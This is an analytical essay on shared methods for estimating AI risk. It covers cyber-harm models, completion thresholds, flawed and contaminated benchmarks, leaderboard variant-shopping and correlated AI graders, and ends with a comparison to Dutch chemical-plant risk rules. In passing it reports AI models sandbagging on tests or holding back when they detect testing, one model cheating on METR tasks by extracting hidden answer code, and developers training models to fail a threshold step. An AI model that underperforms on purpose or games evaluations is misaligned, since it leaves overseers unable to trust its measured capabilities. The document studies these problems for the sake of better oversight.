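Some of the shared errors overstate the risk. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of the total comes from the first four rows, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If it cancelled all the added harm in those rows, the total would fall to about $18 billion. They also chose the values in each row so that the harms sum to $500 billion. The large share that comes from ordinary fraud is therefore a result of their modelling, and a regulator can learn little about the world from it.

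### Stages that depend on each other

An attacker has to get through several stages, such as entering a network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. An analyst can multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance, provided each one is conditional on success at the earlier stages. The estimate will be wrong if the analyst uses average rates and ignores differences in skill between attackers.

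Suppose an attack has three stages, and attackers succeed at each one half the time on average. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 12.5% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if half the attackers are experts who succeed 90% of the time at every stage, and the other half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time, the true rate is 36.5%. The product understates the risk almost threefold because an attacker who gets through one stage is probably good at the next one too. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, where it came from differences between inputs rather than between attackers.

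Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model neglects this kind of correlation. Their stage-by-stage probabilities for taking over a company network multiply to 8.4%, while the test on the simulated network gives 60% for what they describe as the same quantity. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question and use 60%. Using 8.4% would cut the headline total by less than a quarter, since most of that total comes from simpler crimes. A fuller version of the method that calculated all its success rates from stage-by-stage probabilities would be much more exposed to error from neglected correlation.

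Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts for conditional probabilities, but they still leave out some connections, such as the likelihood that easier attacks will attract more attackers. They worry more that AI models may score below their real ability on tests, either because testers don't try hard enough to bring it out or because the models deliberately do badly. This would affect every estimate, because all their risk models take the scores as accurate. They call it a "massive common cause of underestimation" and expect it to outweigh every other parameter once analysts include it. Separate formulas would offer little protection, because a developer's risk models all start from the scores.

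### Nine experts, one scenario

Step 5 needs people who understand both AI and cybercrime, and they are scarce. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds. The human panel therefore covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies.

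For the other eight, the researchers simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences compound, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

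Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. If the humans are, the other eight models may all understate the risk, a possibility Murray and colleagues raise. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because all five are the same AI model. If their errors are highly correlated, the five provide little more information than one independent expert would. With a shared method that relied on them, every developer, including Anthropic's competitors, would be estimating risk with the help of one Anthropic product.

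One mistake of the kind that would spread this way has already occurred. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI reduces the risk. The researchers attributed this partly to supposed friction from using AI tools and partly to the simulated experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

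The human panel has its own limits. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline and seems to have overlooked the baseline. Anterola and colleagues also use the stage probabilities from the panel's scenario for the takeover of a company network, although the scenario was not designed for that attack, whose hardest stages are different.

### A threshold of one completed attack

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyberattacks is much simpler than their harm calculation. An AI model reaches the lowest level if it completes the 32-step network attack at least once, using no more than 100 million tokens (the units of text an AI model reads and writes) per attempt. The developer must then add safeguards. Higher levels cover finding software vulnerabilities autonomously and breaking into well-defended targets. No AI model from before 2026 had completed the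 32-step attack, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both done so by the time the paper appeared.

To keep the result from depending on "a single noisy draw", the proposal uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for the true success rate given the number of successes and trials. The AI model reaches the threshold when the lower end of this interval is above zero. But one success is enough to put it above zero, however many trials are run. The lower end of the 95% interval is 0.25% for one success in ten trials and 0.025% for one in a hundred. The interval therefore adds no protection against a single noisy draw.

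In one sense it doesn't need to. An AI model that can't complete the attack never will, so a single completion proves that the rate isn't zero, unless there was a fault in the test itself, such as a shortcut that its designers left open by mistake. The rule doesn't guard against that either. Chance is a bigger problem in the other direction, when a capable AI model happens to fail every time. The probability of no completions depends on the true rate and the number of trials:

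| True completion rate | No completions in 10 trials | No completions in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |

An AI model that completes the attack one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing every trial in a ten-trial test, which would make it look harmless. A criminal who can run it a hundred times would expect about ten completions. To guard against this, a regulator could use the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is 31% for zero successes in ten trials. For example, the rule could require a developer to show that the true rate is below 5%, which takes 72 trials without a completion.

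### Ways to stay under the threshold

Anterola and colleagues would make developers fix the number of trials in advance, which stops a company from ending the test early while its score is still zero. They don't say what the number should be. If a company registers five trials, an AI model that completes the task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing. Even if every company must run ten trials, one that tests three slightly different versions of that model has a 72% chance that at least one version records no completions, and it can release that one.

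Training is a more reliable way to stay below the threshold. Crossing it requires a full completion, so an AI model only has to fail one of the 32 steps. A developer could train the model to refuse or fumble that step without changing its other abilities, and an attacker could then do the step by hand or with another AI model. The record of shared AI benchmarks suggests that some developers would look for such a step.

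The fixed token budget creates another gap, because performance on the simulated network keeps rising with the number of tokens and researchers have found no plateau. An AI model that needs 150 million tokens to complete an attack will pass a safety test that stops at 100 million, though a well-funded attacker can easily pay for the rest. Anterola and colleagues recognize this and fix the budget so that results are comparable, but this means every developer using the method overlooks the same AI models.

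If regulators used the dollar figure as well, developers could work on lowering that figure instead. Phishing and fraud would probably be the easiest place to start. Halving the added harm in the first four rows of the cyber table would lower the official total by 37% without reducing the harm from intrusions into large companies or infrastructure. The total would then play much the same role as the measurable task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

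The proposed threshold for AI research has a different weakness. OpenAI's framework refers to progress at five times the normal rate for several months, and Anthropic's to double the rate for a year. Anterola and colleagues show that these agree if "several" means three, since both then give twelve extra months of progress. They propose the fivefold version for everyone, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview measures 2.66 times the earlier trend, well short of the threshold.

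The rate is the gain in score divided by the time between releases, so a company can lower it by delaying a release. Under the trend the paper uses, an AI model that gains 21 points in 92 days is progressing at 5.1 times the normal rate and crosses the threshold. If the company delays the release by two weeks, the rate drops to 4.4, but the AI model is just as capable and the company may already be using it for research. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to see AI models before release to prevent this.

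### The case for the proposal

Anterola and colleagues would reply that it is worse for companies to set their thresholds ad hoc and often test against them in private, as they do now. Any company can claim to meet commitments similar to its rivals' while doing less, which puts pressure on the rivals to do less too. They point to April 2026, when OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as a high cyber risk under its own framework and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network but triggered no equivalent commitment, because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. Under the shared threshold, both companies would have had to act.

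They also stress that the threshold is a minimum and that any company may be stricter. If companies also kept using their own stricter methods, much of the diversity that protects against common-mode error would survive, but it is doubtful that many would. The pressure that now drives companies towards the weakest rival's threshold would push them towards the shared minimum, and a company that has met the official standard has little reason to pay for a second analysis that might delay its product.

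Their best answer to the problem of the baseline is that the threshold doesn't depend on it. They argue that a first full completion marks a real change in what AI models can do, and that the threshold would stand even if someone revised all the dollar figures. This protects the threshold from errors in the $500 billion, the success rates and the expert panel, but only by leaving the risk model out of the decision, which now depends entirely on one test. The test and the risk model can also give very different results. With no completions at all, and the values for simpler crimes left unchanged, the harm calculation still gives $49.9 billion for public access, fifty times the limit, while the AI model stays below the threshold.

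A yes-or-no threshold is harder to argue about than a cut-off such as 5%, and an outside body can check it today. But making a shared minimum binding would take new legislation, or something like the EU's Code of Practice, because California's law penalizes a developer only for breaking its own framework.

### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same formula on biological weapons and decided that they couldn't defend any result. Analysts can check all three quantities for cybercrime against records of attacks, break-ins and losses, but they can't check any of them for biological attacks. Sophisticated attempts are so rare that the number per year is effectively zero, no one has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but no data exist to test their estimates.

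There is also no good indicator. The paper found no test that covers the whole process, has been validated by outsiders, and is still too hard for AI models to pass. On written questions about planning, AI models already score near the maximum. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts. The closest thing to a test of the whole process is a series of trials in which Anthropic measures how much its AI models help people write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials are small, no other group can repeat them, and newer AI models may notice that they are being tested and hold back.

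The structure of the risk model is also in dispute. If an attacker must pass every stage, physical and practical obstacles keep the overall probability low however much an AI model helps with planning. But some stages have several routes. If a stage has three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance of getting through is 27%, so a model that includes only one route understates that chance almost threefold. The authors also expect AI design tools and laboratory automation to weaken the practical obstacles over time.

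They describe the threshold they would like to set instead of fixing a number. It would apply when an AI model multiplies the chance of a successful attack by some agreed factor, such as 2, in the 90th percentile of simulated outcomes, and the increase comes from the stages that now hold attackers back. The estimates needed to apply it don't exist yet. Leaving the number out means companies go on using their own verbal thresholds, but it keeps a guess from becoming every developer's official figure. To settle the disputed structure, Anterola and colleagues want a panel that draws on more than one company's AI models. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop also preferred several risk models to one.

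## Shared AI tests as targets

No shared method for estimating AI risk is in force, so the closest evidence comes from the public benchmarks that developers have shared for years and quote whenever they release a system. Most benchmarks measure useful abilities, so companies want high scores. They would want low scores on a test of dangerous abilities, so any deliberate distortion would push scores down. But the two kinds of test overlap. OpenAI, for example, uses coding benchmarks to track abilities that matter under its Preparedness Framework, so a fault in a coding benchmark can affect a judgement about risk.

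A shared test can mislead people if AI models were trained on its answers, if companies publish only their best results, or if the test contains mistakes that affect everyone who uses it.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. An AI model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. Scores on the resulting set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of product launches.

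By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's search for the reason. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its AI model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. In one task the tests require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

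The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no AI model could legitimately score more than about 84%, so the best scores were already near that limit.

Some AI models were passing tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose over the six months.

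OpenAI then used another AI model, GPT-5, to question systems from three companies about the tasks. All three reproduced parts of the original repairs or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another AI model to check for leaks. This is good evidence that all three systems had seen some of the tasks before, but it doesn't measure how much that raised each company's score.

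This exposure did not require cheating, because developers train on public code and the tasks came from public code. On a test of dangerous capabilities, such accidental exposure would make every AI model look more dangerous than it is, while tests that reject correct answers would make every AI model look safer. The two errors partly offset each other in SWE-bench Verified, and a user who saw only the score could not tell which was larger.

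OpenAI advised everyone to move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less evidence of exposure. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

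If the engineers are right that only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, a system that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a hundred broken ones. Some of those have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes.

The replacement benchmark repeated the old one's fault because its designers built it in much the same way. Both benchmarks use tests from the records of software projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions. A regulator who replaces a benchmark that is no longer useful with a similar one may therefore keep much of the common-mode error.

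Sharing a test also makes its faults easier to find. OpenAI could audit these benchmarks because they were public, and it had reason to because many developers relied on them. A company's private test may contain just as many faults, but outsiders cannot find them. Still, SWE-bench Verified was in use for eighteen months before this audit appeared, even though engineers had checked every task at the start.

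### Choosing which result to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The operators convert the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased variants in private and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

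This is method shopping, except that the company picks the highest of several noisy results instead of the lowest. How much the company gains is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper reports gains that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also tested it on the real leaderboard, where two identical copies of one AI model scored 1052 and 1069, with four competitors in between. Two different versions of a larger AI model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine competitors in between.

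LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. It estimated that a company gains about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released version. It added that any provider may test variants in advance, under a policy public since March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena is defending its own leaderboard and several of the critics work for Cohere, which has AI models on it.

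LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, because new votes will lower the score of a variant that came top by chance. But a variant can also come top because it suits the people who vote on this particular website, and new votes from the same people will then keep its score high. Singh and colleagues tested how far training can produce this kind of fit by raising the share of Arena data in a fixed amount of training from zero to 70%. The AI model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result need not hold for the Arena itself. This objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how large the effect on the Arena is. Developers have unequal opportunities to train this way, since Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's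 data.

The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies, on Twitter, did not address companies choosing among dozens of model variants, which he thought was the paper's most interesting point. In its longer response, LMArena promised to label a model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the model's developer had tested more than ten variants at once.

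A company could release whichever candidate model scored lowest on a danger test. Retesting that model on fresh trials would remove the effect of luck on its score, as new votes do on the Arena, but it would not help if the model had learned to fail the official tasks in particular. Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, that companies should not be able to withdraw any result once they have submitted a model, would also apply here, because a regulator who saw every score would at least know that the company had chosen among candidates.

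### One AI model, several figures

Even an honest tester with a sound test must make choices that can greatly change the result. METR measures AI models by their *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats cheating attempts.

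| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the AI model was not far ahead of its rivals.

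Suppose a regulator set a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. With the same AI model and the same data, a company that counted cheating as failure would be well under the threshold, and a company that excluded the cheating attempts would be well over it. Both rules are defensible, so a company could choose whichever gave the lower risk estimate. A common rule would end this method shopping but would create another loophole. If cheating counts as failure, an AI model that cheats more often gets a shorter time horizon, so a company that does nothing to reduce cheating reports a lower risk.

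ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. It shows how much a score can depend on the *harness*, the software that controls what an AI model remembers and which tools it can use, although it isn't a test of danger. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving earlier reasoning and condensing long histories, its best score was 99.9%.

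Those two scores come from different settings for how long the AI model reasons, but at the maximum setting the gap is nearly as wide, 62.7% against 98.6%. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the harness with OpenAI's features. OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier in an older system, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the system's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company turned on the two features.

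Many readers never learned which harness a score came from. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publication. One of them, a rate of false statements, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup.

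ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows companies to be compared like for like. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. For estimating risk, OpenAI's argument is stronger, since an attacker will use whatever works best. A regulator who prescribed only the standard harness would have comparable figures but would have underestimated Astra by 36 points. The standard harness would underestimate other companies' systems too, though perhaps by different amounts. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses. A shared risk method could likewise use one common setup to compare companies and the strongest known setup to decide whether an AI model is over a threshold.

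### AI models that make the same mistakes

Language models now grade the answers on many tests because human graders are slow and expensive. Murray and colleagues' cyber study used them in place of experts. Using models from several companies protects against common-mode error only if the models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked this using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The one run by the company Hugging Face had 349 AI models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most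 questions have nine wrong answers, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers will tempt anyone who half understands the question. The more important finding for the future is that pairs of accurate AI models shared more of their mistakes than pairs of weak ones, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models from the same company.

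Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two AI models would agree, given their accuracy, if their mistakes were independent. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should agree on 82%, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 0.09 out of a possible 0.18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands of ability and compared each with the others in its band that came from different developers. Similarity rose with ability. Harder questions explained little of the trend,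 but the researchers could not establish its cause, and they covered only multiple-choice questions.

An AI grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues found that graders therefore overrated AI models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Goel and colleagues found that AI models marking free-text answers favoured systems that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

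In a danger test, underrating stronger systems is the more serious problem. A grader with less knowledge than the system it is marking will tend to reject unfamiliar correct answers, and so understate what the most capable systems can do. If a shared method prescribed one grader, every company with a leading system would benefit from this mistake.

Adding graders to a panel helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, the three provide about as much information as 1.4 independent graders, and five graders with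 the same correlation would provide about as much as 1.5. On a second set of examples, about safety, their accuracy dropped to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

Mixing strong and weak graders made their errors less alike. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open AI models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the 400 examples, while the three leading systems from different companies scored 93.3% by themselves. The gap is only about seven examples, but the extra independent information did not improve the verdicts here. Changing the type of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI grader and finds that the two tend to make the same errors.

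Anterola and colleagues want a panel of several companies' AI models for biological risk, but these results suggest that the models could agree and still all be wrong. However, the measured correlations come from marking answers, and could be higher or lower for estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers.

### Why older test sets held up

Long before language models, researchers worried that reusing a test would make its results less reliable, but when they checked, they found less of a problem than they had feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Other researchers had used the old images for almost a decade to decide which designs to keep. If those designs had merely adapted to the old images, the apparent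 progress should have shrunk on the new ones. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the designs hardly changed, and improvements on the old images went with even larger improvements on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

The reused test ranked image-recognition systems roughly correctly but scored them too high. That is good enough for choosing between systems, but not for applying a fixed threshold. A wrong baseline in the proposed cyber method would have much the same effect.

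*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) covers more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could check their entries repeatedly on one part of the data, while the final ranking depended on another part that the organizers used only once. The two sets of scores mostly matched, with little sign that contestants had adapted their entries to the first part.

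In both studies, researchers gradually learn about a test from the scores they get back. Developers trained the image-recognition systems on a separate collection of pictures, but language models learn from a large part of the internet, which may include the test and its answers, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Kaggle's contestants also had little to gain from fitting the visible data, because the prizes depended on the hidden data. This supports using hidden tests, but a company assessed by a published risk method would have much to gain from fitting the data it can see. AI models can also sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, which was not a concern with image classifiers.

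Danger tests differ from ImageNet most in the score the test-taker wants. The evidence from 2019 comes entirely from people who were trying to do well. A researcher who wanted a high score on ImageNet usually had to build a system that was better at recognizing images, so most of the effort to raise the score also went into improving that ability. But a developer who wants a low score on a danger test can train the system to fail without making it any safer.

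## Chemical plants: many answers for one site, then one prescribed method

Nobody knows how much AI developers' risk estimates would differ if they all assessed the same system in good faith. European researchers have measured this variation for chemical plants, and one country responded to such differences by prescribing a single method.

A *quantitative risk assessment* of a hazardous plant works much like the power grid example. Analysts list accident scenarios, such as a burst tank or a broken pipe, and give each one a frequency per year, usually from general records of how often such equipment fails. Then they calculate how much gas would escape, how far the cloud would drift, and what dose would be fatal. Adding up the scenarios gives the *individual risk* at each point on a map, the yearly probability that someone who stayed there permanently, without shelter, would die in an accident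 at the plant. A *risk contour* is a line through points of equal risk. In the Netherlands the most important contour is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million per year, because the law bans houses and schools inside it.

### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a first comparison between about 1988 and 1990. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project aimed to compare methods, models and data on one ammonia store and find out how large the uncertainties were and where they came from. Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results in 1992. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013), in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, cite these results as evidence that risk calculations depend heavily on expert judgement.

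The second comparison, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe it in detail in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. Seven teams, including the British safety regulator and several national research institutes, analysed an ammonia plant. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurized tanks for 100 tonnes each, supplied by ship, truck and pipeline. The teams received the same documents and answers from the plant's staff, and agreed on eleven accidents that they would all analyse. Six teams estimated how frequent the accidents would be, and the seventh only counted how many safeguards would have to fail.

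The teams' frequency estimates for the same accident differed by up to four orders of magnitude. Much of this difference arose because the teams interpreted the plant differently. For a leak from the main feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres of pipe and another counted 1,000. Some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was empty and others did not. They also used different databases, or took different numbers from the same database. The organizers then gave every team the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest for five of the accidents.

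| Accident | First round | With common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch distribution pipe | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues put the remaining spread at one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck's unloading arm as the only exception. But in their own figures, the estimates for four of the eleven accidents still differ by more than a factor of 100. Such gaps can arise when a team has to guess. For the unloading arm, one team divided the failure into four causes but had data for only one, and its guesses about the other three largely determined its estimate. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold between rounds, an increase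 the report doesn't explain.

Common inputs brought the teams' estimates for pipes close together, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Four of the six teams estimated that the feed pipe would fail between 0.9 and 1 times in a million years, because all four had started from a general failure rate of about one per ten million metres of pipe per year. If that rate is wrong, all four estimates are wrong. ASSURANCE could measure how far the teams' own errors spread their estimates, but it couldn't measure an error they shared, because nobody knew the true frequencies.

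The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank broke and spilled ammonia on the water, their estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. In calm weather, their estimates of how far the cloud could kill ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. They also defined "catastrophic rupture" of the big refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that all the contents escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and one that only part of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty.

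### From frequencies to a line on a map

The final contours varied much less than the frequencies. Five teams produced comparable contours, and the average distance to the 10⁻⁶ line ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. A planner applying the Dutch limit would therefore have banned housing on 2.1 square kilometres using one team's contour and on 8.8 using another's. The distance to the 10⁻⁵ line ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres.

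The teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six teams that gave frequencies ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident or among the least likely, and most chose the same accident as the most likely. As with the old image-recognition tests, the ranking was more reliable than the numbers themselves, but a legal limit depends on the numbers.

Some of the differences between teams were systematic. One team gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents in the first round, and its contours were also the largest. A plant operator who knew this would hire a different team, which is a way to shop for a method without asking anyone to distort an estimate.

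An analyst's own error range is not a reliable guide to the uncertainty either. Lauridsen and colleagues recall an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the differences between the teams. A regulator who saw only one assessment would have underestimated the uncertainty. Bank supervisors face a similar problem when banks estimate the risk of the same assets.

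### The Dutch prescribe one method

In the Netherlands these differences had legal consequences once the government made the 10⁻⁶ limit binding in 2004. A contour that moved by a few metres could stop a housing project or force a company to pay for changes. Legislators considered it unacceptable that the outcome could depend on which model a consultant chose.

*Benchmark risk analysis models* (2002), a study by RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, compared five sets of tools on one invented plant. The participants were supposed to follow the same official guidelines, but all of them departed from them somewhere because of software, convenience or principle. Most results fell within one order of magnitude. RIVM considered this a huge improvement on earlier exercises, but doubted that the spread would shrink much further unless the guidelines became law.

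Even so, the contours could differ by hundreds of metres depending on the consultant and the software, according to RIVM's *Handleiding Risicoberekeningen Bevi* (2018), the reference manual that came out of this debate. In 2006 the government chose a single software package, SAFETI-NL, and made it compulsory in 2008. The manual fixes most of what a consultant used to decide. It sets three scenarios for a storage tank: everything escapes at once, everything escapes within ten minutes, or the tank leaks through a 10-millimetre hole. It also gives the failure frequencies. Consultants still have to describe the plant correctly, but they all use the same scenarios, the same formulas and mostly the same input values.

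Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) report in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* that results became substantially more uniform. They work at RIVM, which manages the method, and they give no before-and-after measurement of the spread, so it is unclear how much it shrank. A clearer benefit is that local authorities can rerun the calculation, because they have the same software and receive the consultant's input files. They have found that the data in a written assessment sometimes differ from the data in the files, often because of copying mistakes.

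The simpler procedure also attracted inexperienced users. An organization could qualify for a licence by sending one employee on a four-day course. By 2010 about 190 organizations had a licence, though the whole country needed only about 250 assessments a year. A consultant who misunderstood the plant could still get the assessment wrong while using the prescribed method. Uijt de Haag and colleagues report that the quality of the assessments fluctuated strongly.

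The current rules keep the same arrangement, setting fixed distances for some activities and requiring a calculation with RIVM's Calculation Guideline and Safeti-NL for others. RIVM issued new explanatory notes in July 2025. The government has also planned to use Safeti-NL for transport and gas pipelines, which have had their own programs. RIVM's *Risk calculation methods* explains that using several programs can produce slightly different results for comparable situations.

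### Old failure rates and missing safety measures

The strongest criticism came in an unsolicited 2010 report by the Hazardous Substances Council, a government advisory body, whose findings Van Xanten and colleagues summarize. The Council examined one accident in detail, the explosion of a tank of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) at a filling station. When such a tank bursts, the liquid boils almost instantly and can ignite in a fireball. This explosion, called a BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion), largely determines how close to a filling station people may build.

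The Council needed an extensive investigation to find out where the prescribed probability came from. The figure went back to three studies from 1969, 1974 and 1975, mostly of steam vessels. A Dutch study in 1982 then cut the failure rate by a factor of at least ten without a thorough argument, and the lower rate passed into the manual. The resulting probability of a BLEVE was between 0.7 and 2.5 in ten million per year. British regulators used one in a hundred thousand for fixed installations, which is 40 to 140 times higher.

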